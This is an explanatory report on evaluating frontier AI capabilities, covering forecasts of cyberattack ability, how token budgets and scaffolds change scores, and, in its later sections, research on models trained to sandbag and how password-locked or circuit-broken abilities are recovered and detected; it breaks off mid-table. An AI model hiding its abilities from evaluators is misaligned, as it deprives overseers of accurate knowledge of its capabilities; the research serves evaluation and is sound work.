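Suppose a dangerous task has about 35 steps, and a model must complete every one. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would probably fail all ten runs of a test. If its successor had a 99% chance, it would complete the task in about seven runs out of ten. The chance of completing each step would have risen by only nine percentage points, perhaps smoothly, but completing the whole task would have gone from rare to likely.

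Even a good forecast of a model's success rate at each step leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often it will complete the whole task. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will succeed at each step 95% of the time, plus or minus three percentage points. At 92%, the model would complete the task 7% of the time. At 98%, it would do so 52% of the time. If the developer's threshold depends on complete attacks, the developer could not tell from this forecast whether the model would succeed occasionally or routinely.

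Partial scores still help because they rise before any model completes the whole attack. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps when no model had yet finished. AISI could see that models were getting well into the attack, which a count of completed attacks would not have shown. Partial progress can also be dangerous if a skilled person is ready to take over where the model gets stuck.

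Testers can't convert an average number of steps into a chance of completion. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 16 would imply a 22% chance of finishing, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply 46%. Mythos Preview finished three times in ten, and Opus 4.6 did not finish at all. There were too few runs to reject the assumption of equal difficulty, but real steps certainly differ, and one very hard step near the end can block a model that handles everything else. It therefore helps to record where each run stops. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the steps into nine milestones for this kind of scoring.

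The calculation also leaves out second attempts. A model can often recover from a mistake if it has tokens left, so its chance of getting past each step depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

### Attempts to predict jumps

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when larger models would start to succeed at tasks on which smaller models performed at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models, and that with more fine-tuning data it appears in still less capable ones. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated to predict when models would succeed without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed.

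This gives useful warning, but only a fairly short way ahead. The method also needs training examples of the task. A developer can find plenty of school mathematics problems, but examples of a new kind of cyberattack or a weapons procedure may be scarce and too dangerous to collect.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used benchmark scores from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying dimensions of ability explained most of the differences in scores, and that model families varied in how efficiently they turned training compute into those abilities. Performance on several supposedly emergent tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the researchers could predict the larger models' performance from that of weaker ones.

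In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) applied related ideas to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. They compared six forecasting methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as the main pattern in a model's scores across many benchmarks, and then used it to predict the benchmark score.

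The forecasts depended heavily on elicitation. For SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 54% at the start of 2026 for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. Apollo Research, where several of them worked, describes the lower forecast as conservative because it assumes no optimised scaffold or extra inference compute. A developer that wants to know what a determined attacker could do should use the higher forecast.

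Smooth average curves can also hide variation between training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting point. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some runs learning the skill and others failing. Increasing model size gradually changed the proportion that succeeded. The team found similar effects in groups of language models tested on MMLU.

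Developers can rarely afford to train a frontier model several times, so they usually see one result at each size. Suppose 10% of training runs learn a skill at one size and 60% learn it at the next. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 54% chance that the smaller model will lack the skill and the larger one will have it (0.9 × 0.6). This would look like a sudden jump, although the probability of learning the skill may have risen smoothly. Failing to find the skill in the smaller model would also be poor evidence about another model trained the same way.

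Forecasts of AI's cyberattack capabilities have recently been too low. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a November 2025 estimate that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's conclusion that this evidence could not establish when AI would reach particular thresholds.

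### From no solutions to all solutions

AISI's results on Zero Energy look like a jump. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

The test conditions limit what these results show about real companies. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and gave the network automated security controls but no active defenders. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

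The setup error did not give the models login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from inside and outside the network.

The difference between Sol and the Astra models is also less certain than "none" and "all" suggest. If Sol had 12 attempts, failing all of them would rule out only success rates above 22%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes rule out rates below 78%. If Zero Energy were a chain of 32 equally difficult steps, the success rate at each step would only have to rise from 95.4% to 99.2% to raise the overall rate from 22% to 78%. The real network may not work like that, but a modest improvement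 in reliability can greatly increase the share of attacks completed.

An elicitation gap might also explain some of the difference. Thesis9 notes that AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. OpenAI now uses the name Sol for a cheaper line of models than Astra, so the comparison may reflect a difference in size as well as two months of progress.

The headline results count only complete solutions, so they don't show whether Sol nearly solved the network or barely got started, or whether partial scores gave any warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers a more graded comparison on a different test. Out of 226 cybersecurity challenges based on real systems, Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The increase is large, but Sol already had substantial ability, and Astra still failed most of the challenges.

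Completion counts also can't show improvement once every run succeeds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every run, but the median time to solve it fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost from $429 to $168. AISI described its results as a lower bound.

### When to test if training methods drive progress

Most early scaling studies treated training compute as the main measure of progress. Compute is a convenient guide to when to test, because developers know before a training run begins how much it will use. It works less well if a developer can make a much more capable model with the same amount of compute.

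Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He said that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. An outside tester who relied on such estimates could wrongly attribute a gain to a larger training run and expect the next gain only from an even larger one.

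Pretraining loss has a related weakness, because it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan still thinks loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use loss and other measurements to set common limits, and agree not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

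oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives several examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137.

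These figures also show a limit of Du and colleagues' loss threshold. A developer that tested only when pretraining loss reached a new low would have tested GPT-4.5 but could have skipped o1, which scored higher on this index. Loss might still predict the capabilities that pretraining alone will produce, but dangerous abilities that need long sequences of actions may depend heavily on what is done to the model after pretraining.

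Epoch AI, a research group, gives some outside support for the importance of later training. It found that the best score on its own capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration started around April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the acceleration. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because developers need it to discover better methods.

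Developers therefore have reason to test during reinforcement learning as well as after pretraining, and again when they substantially change their training methods or scaffolds. If they wait for the next large pretraining run, a much more capable model could be in use inside the company before anyone has tested it. Full cyber ranges are too slow and expensive to run on every checkpoint, but developers can run cheaper, graded tests often and bring forward the expensive ones when scores start to rise. Tests should be frequent enough that the largest plausible improvement between them would still leave the model below the threshold. Outside testers can follow such a schedule only if the developer tells them when it has changed the model, because neither a new model name nor a public estimate of compute is a reliable sign of a change.

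## Experiments that vary how hard the tester tries

A model's score depends partly on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation. Researchers can measure this by keeping the model and tasks the same and changing one condition at a time. Some changes multiply the score, while others have no effect distinguishable from chance.

### What a tester can change

The easiest thing to change is the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and a GPT-3 model's score on one set rose from about 18% to 79%. The model scored 93% when the prompt included eight solved problems with their reasoning written out, but about 34% when the eight examples gave only the answers. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so the phrase adds little, but a tester who switches reasoning off to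 save money may still lower the score.

Tools let a model run code, search the web or check whether an exploit works, and the scaffold determines how the model uses them. The simplest common design is ReAct, the reason-and-act loop that AISI uses on The Last Ones. In more elaborate scaffolds, one copy of the model writes a plan, another carries it out and a third reviews the work.

A tester can let the model use more inference compute, either in one long run or in several separate attempts. A long run gives the model time to explore, notice mistakes and change course. If the model makes separate attempts, the tester may count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. With enough access, the tester can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which sometimes reveals abilities that prompting does not.

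In a 2023 survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each of many of these techniques. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a similar range of five to twenty times. These figures come from particular benchmarks, so testers can't use them to predict how much a new model would gain on a new task. But they show that work on prompts and scaffolds can improve performance as much as a much larger training run.

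### Larger token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues at AISI measured how inference compute affects evaluation results. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added existing AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

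Every model used the same ReAct-style scaffold and had five runs at each task. The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the cyber range. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, although the scaffold stopped it if it kept submitting the same one. McFadyen and colleagues ran everything on the five main benchmarks twice, once with the model told after each submission whether it was right, and once with the model told only that the scaffold had saved its answer.

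For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The cumulative success curve, *y*(*t*), is the share of runs that had succeeded by the time they had used *t* tokens. A single set of long runs therefore gives an estimate of the score at every smaller budget.

The slope at the right-hand end of the curve indicates whether the budget was large enough. The researchers defined growth at the cap as

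*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The quantity *g* is the gain in success rate over the last doubling of the token budget, expressed as percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. If success rose from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million, *g* would be about 10. A curve counted as levelling off if *g* was below 1.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain over the usual budget | Models still improving at the cap |
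|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
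| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| 71 hacking exercises | not compared | 50 million | not compared | All ten |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | not compared | 100 million | not compared | Three of five |

Tokens matter on the software benchmarks too, but the gains there were small because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and models had no such way to check their answers to HealthBench's medical questions.

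The FrontierMath result is the least certain. The researchers used only 12 problems, the gain varied greatly between models, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. A small gain is also enough to count as "still improving". With 71 hacking exercises and five runs at each, two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens push *g* above 1. But AISI has other evidence that the late gains in hacking are real. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, and that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on two cyber ranges, with no plateau.

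Results also depend on how the tester divides the token budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total number of tokens among ten shorter runs, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions that models solved at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same change added only three percentage points on average, and three of the newer models did worse. A model needs enough tokens in a single run to make progress on a long mathematical or software task, so ten short runs can all stop too early.

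### Why a fixed budget can hide more in newer models

A token limit barely lowers the score of a weak model that can't solve the hard tasks at any budget. A stronger model might have solved some of those tasks with more tokens, so the same limit hides more of its ability.

The task-level results fit this explanation. On all six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared older and newer models, the newer ones could solve more tasks, and on four of the six the improvement was larger on harder tasks. On all but HealthBench, newer models also succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. Much of the progress was therefore on tasks that models tend not to finish within a small budget.

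Models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. An hour of human work corresponded to millions of tokens, and a week to billions. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

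The token budget affects estimates of progress as well as individual scores. AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tracked models at the smaller budget would have underestimated both their current ability and how fast it was growing.

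The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is slightly beyond what AISI could measure directly. AISI had earlier said that the longest task in its hacking suite takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also succeeded almost every time at the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. For those models, the main problem was a lack of harder tasks, which a larger token budget can't fix. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

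### The same model in different scaffolds

Evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. In one example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. But a model's score can also change when someone repeats the same test, and few comparisons have measured that variation.

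In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code and two other coding scaffolds, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold. On a larger set of 447 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points between scaffolds in eight of 12 comparisons.

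Some differences in the remaining cases were large, but they did not consistently favour one scaffold. OpenCode trailed the others by eight or nine points with one Qwen model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. The Qwen deficit was associated with a technical fault in which some answers hit a length limit and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue them. With 45 tasks, a tester would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

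In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR also found little benefit from specialised coding scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simple ReAct loop as in Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own scaffold. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million barely changed the result. One reason METR suggests is that these products are mostly designed for a person who checks in on the work, whereas its test tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was present.

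Scaffolds mattered more in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which used general research tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Starace ran five models in a ReAct loop and in two scaffolds with a separate planning stage. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only six points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but with the affected runs excluded, Opus gained the most from a change of scaffold of the three Anthropic models.

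Two features of that experiment probably widened the gap. The ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to control costs, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may add much less when the model already reasons at length.

More complicated scaffolds are not necessarily better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, scored 76.8% on a software benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5. A much richer scaffold scored 77.6%. The scores come from separate reports rather than a controlled comparison, but they are consistent with Liu and Han's average result. Developers have had years to adapt models and scaffolds to ordinary coding, so a better scaffold may help more on less familiar work. In the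 Booz Allen ranking, for example, a cheap scaffold closed the gap between models.

A scaffold that works and is well connected to the benchmark matters more than a sophisticated one. Liu and Han cite another comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who saw only the lower score could easily blame the model for a software problem.

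Scaffolds can also distort tests of propensity. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering traits such as bias and flattery. Two scaffolds changed the pooled scores by less than two points. A third, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points. This scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the copies were answering a different question. In a separate experiment, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras attributes this to the measurement rather than to a change in the models, since the two formats were also scored differently.

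### Outdated models in published research

Many academic studies start with an old or weak model and so don't reach the stage of comparing scaffolds. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. Where they could, they used Epoch AI's index of overall capability to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran the test.

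The median paper was 10.45 points behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about eight points apart on the same index. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Roughly one in 11 papers from 2025 included no model stronger than GPT-3.5, although this count includes many papers that said only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the test, so the audit assumed that the other tests took place about 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Those papers may be more careful than average, but the smaller gap is a reason not to rely on the exact value of the main estimate.

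Readers often can't tell how well the researchers drew out the model's abilities either. Of the full-text papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% said whether it was on. Of those that tested a model that could use tools, 5.6% said whether it had any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A policymaker could read that AI fails at a task when the researchers had tested one old model, without tools, on its default settings.

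Small handicaps can add up. If nine settings each reduced a score by 10%, and their effects were independent, only 39% of the score would remain. Gringras and Salahshoor construct an example in which a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark falls to 9.9% after nine downgrades. The example is an illustration, because they estimated six of the nine steps indirectly and the other three also involved switching to an older model.

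The audit does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, since nobody reran the tests with better models. It also did not find that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit covers ordinary professional tasks, not dangerous capabilities. Still, a published finding that a model failed a task is weak evidence about a current model unless the paper reports which model was tested, when and how.

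### Tests that are too generous

Better elicitation can also produce a score that no real user would get, for example when testers tell the model whether its answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues gave the model this feedback, but only nine when they did not.

Whether it is fair to give the model feedback depends on the task. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, so feedback in a hacking test is realistic. A novice following a laboratory protocol may wait days for a result and not know which step went wrong. Feedback made much less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rose 16 points with it and 13 points without it.

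The study counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, even without feedback. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being right, twelve answers would include a correct one 46% of the time, but a user with no way to check them wouldn't know which to trust. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another AI model could often pick out the correct answer on some benchmarks, so real users may be able to get part of the advantage of multiple submissions.

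Taking the best of many attempts also counts some grading errors as successes. On HealthBench, splitting the budget among ten runs appeared to raise the success rate from 50% to 78%. But an AI model graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger graders by a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. That is true of an average score, but when one pass in ten attempts is enough, grading one answer too harshly doesn't offset grading another too generously. Some of the 28-point gain is therefore probably due to grading errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

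A score may also depend on spending more than an attacker would. This is not yet a strong objection in cybersecurity, because AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which even a petty criminal could afford. Cost could matter more for tasks that need billions of tokens, although falling prices will make those affordable too. Testers can address this by publishing the cost beside the score. Successes that come from cheating are a separate problem, because they don't show that the model has the ability, however much the tester spends.

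### Deciding when to stop

A tester can always try another prompt or a larger budget, so testers need a rule for when to stop. METR (2024) sorts failures by cause. Some are "spurious", such as a formatting mistake that anyone could easily fix. Testers should fix all of these or count the run as a success. Other failures reflect a "real" limitation with no obvious remedy. Testers should make an honest attempt to overcome these on practice tasks, but not help the model past them in the test itself. A third category covers fixes that work on one kind of task but may cause problems on others.

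Following this rule takes a lot of work because someone must read the records of failed runs. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* aims for an amount of elicitation that a small, experienced team could complete within a month. A standard based on effort is easy to check, but a month's work may be too little for a new kind of model. Correcting mistakes by hand can also make a model look more independent than it is. Such corrections are reasonable for testing what a person could do with the model, but less so for testing what the model could do alone.

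Another approach is to raise the budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way, by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. If the score is well above zero, a flat curve is good evidence that more tokens won't help in that scaffold, but if every run has failed, it can be misleading. A tester who counted only complete attacks on The Last Ones would have seen a score of zero up to 30 million tokens and might have stopped just before the first success, which is another reason to record partial progress.

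Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small token budgets, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at large ones, because models spend tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the budget where it is lowest. That is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but can be a poor way to find the limit of a model's ability. Suppose 5% of runs succeed with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and that a million tokens cost 20 cents. If every run used its full budget, a success would cost $8 at the smaller budget and $33 at the larger one. Testing only at the smaller budget would miss every task that no short run can solve.

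When a tester's budget runs out before scores plateau, the slope of the curve can help set the safety margin *m*, the allowance for what better elicitation might add. Suppose a model scores 40% at 50 million tokens and is gaining six points per tenfold increase. An attacker with 100 times the budget might get about 52%, so *m* should be at least 12 points, plus an allowance for better scaffolds and prompts. This assumes the slope stays the same, which it might not, especially if the estimate rests on a few late successes. AISI is still working on ways to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones.

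The tester also has to decide which attackers' effort to match. AISI distinguishes potential attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A test meant to match the effort of a lone novice can reasonably stop earlier than one meant to match a government's.

The tester should read enough failed runs to know that few have an easy fix, and raise the budget until partial progress levels off or the likely attacker could no longer pay. The tester should also try a second scaffold of a different design and compare any gain with the variation between repeated runs. A large gain means the first scaffold was not good enough, and further gains may be possible. A gain no larger than that variation is some evidence that the remaining gap between the measured score and what the model can do is small, though both scaffolds could share a weakness.

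Outsiders can judge how hard testers tried only if the testers publish what they did. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 gave no token limit. When a source doesn't state the limit, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

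## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

If a second scaffold doesn't raise a model's score, the model might still be able to score higher. Nobody knows the best score *c* that a real frontier model could reach, so testers can't measure how close an elicitation method gets to it. To avoid this problem, researchers train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then try to recover the ability and compare the result with what they know the model can do. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

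### Models locked with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the usual design. They fine-tuned a model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would record. Later studies report recovery, the share of this gap that a method closes:

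recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises its score to 50% without the password recovers 75% of the difference.

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, critiques of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of good answers, without using the password. On tasks that needed long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

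Poor demonstrations worked less well, no matter how many there were. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models performed better than Llama-7B but often far below their own best. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Training on demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that was not part of the locking were not very effective. Training on the dangerous task itself is therefore the safest choice.

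If testers have no demonstrations but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques. On mathematics, training often stalled because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

### A harder lock

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added a more robust way of hiding an ability, based on circuit-breaking. This method disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. The paper compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

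On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability from the circuit-broken models. A tester who had tried the methods only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted prompting too much. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

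Another team has since measured several methods on the models from *The Elicitation Game*. Their paper, *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), reports these accuracies for two versions of Mistral, an open model. The "instruct" version has had extra training to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
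|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

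Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. The circuit-broken base model scored more than twice that with one kind of prompt but barely beat it with the other. Neither kind helped the circuit-broken instruct model much. Prompting can therefore recover a hidden multiple-choice ability, but a tester can't count on any particular prompt to do it.

Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, given how well it had worked for Greenblatt and colleagues. The likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used a small number of demonstrations drawn from MMLU, while the original researchers had locked these models with questions about hazardous knowledge. The low scores are probably better evidence against fine-tuning on a few off-topic examples than against fine-tuning in general.

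### Changing what happens inside the model

The last row of the table comes from Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They recorded the activity of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while the model answered questions honestly and while it followed an instruction to sandbag on the same questions. They then linked heads whose activity varied together and sorted the heads into groups. In all four models, and with all four ways of forming the groups, heads had fewer links within their own group when the model was sandbagging.

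They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered part of the hidden performance and reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The benefit varied a lot between models. When Llama-3.3-70B was sandbagging on MMLU and was given five solved examples, switching off the heads raised its score from 20% to 47%. For Qwen3-32B, the same step raised the score only from 73% to 76.5%.

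Training small adjustments to the selected heads worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four models in the table. It was the best method on the circuit-broken instruct model, but on the others a good prompt did about as well or better. Niyigaba and colleagues say they have not shown that the changes in the links cause sandbagging.

Steering may also work better than *The Elicitation Game* suggested. Ordinary steering adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead found the direction in which honest and sandbagging activity differed. They then set the model's position along that direction to the honest value. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the position crossed a threshold, then rose sharply, so a push that was too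 small would have seemed to have no effect. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on 11 password-locked models, about the same as fine-tuning. It recovered 99% and 94% on the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a Gemma model.

However, Le and colleagues found the honest value for these models by running them with the password, which a real tester would not have. A tester might manage without the password by finding a harmless subject on which the model sometimes answers honestly, because a direction found with school science questions also recovered hidden hazardous knowledge. But the direction differed depending on whether a model sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so testers can't find one direction in a practice model and use it for all models.

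*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines why the edit works. In their account, a model's early layers encode whether to sandbag and a later layer uses that information to determine the answer, so an edit must come between the two. A single edit worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On circuit-broken models it failed at every layer. The researchers unlocked those models by replaying stored activity from a prompt containing the password. The password's exact content mattered surprisingly little, but a tester would still need to know that some kind of password existed.

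### Telling a sandbagger from a weak model

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise that AISI ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

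Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a much smaller model. Cedar sandbagged broadly, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The first team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make false accusations more likely.

The detecting team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or 50% or less for a harmless model.

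| Model | What it was | Team's estimate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
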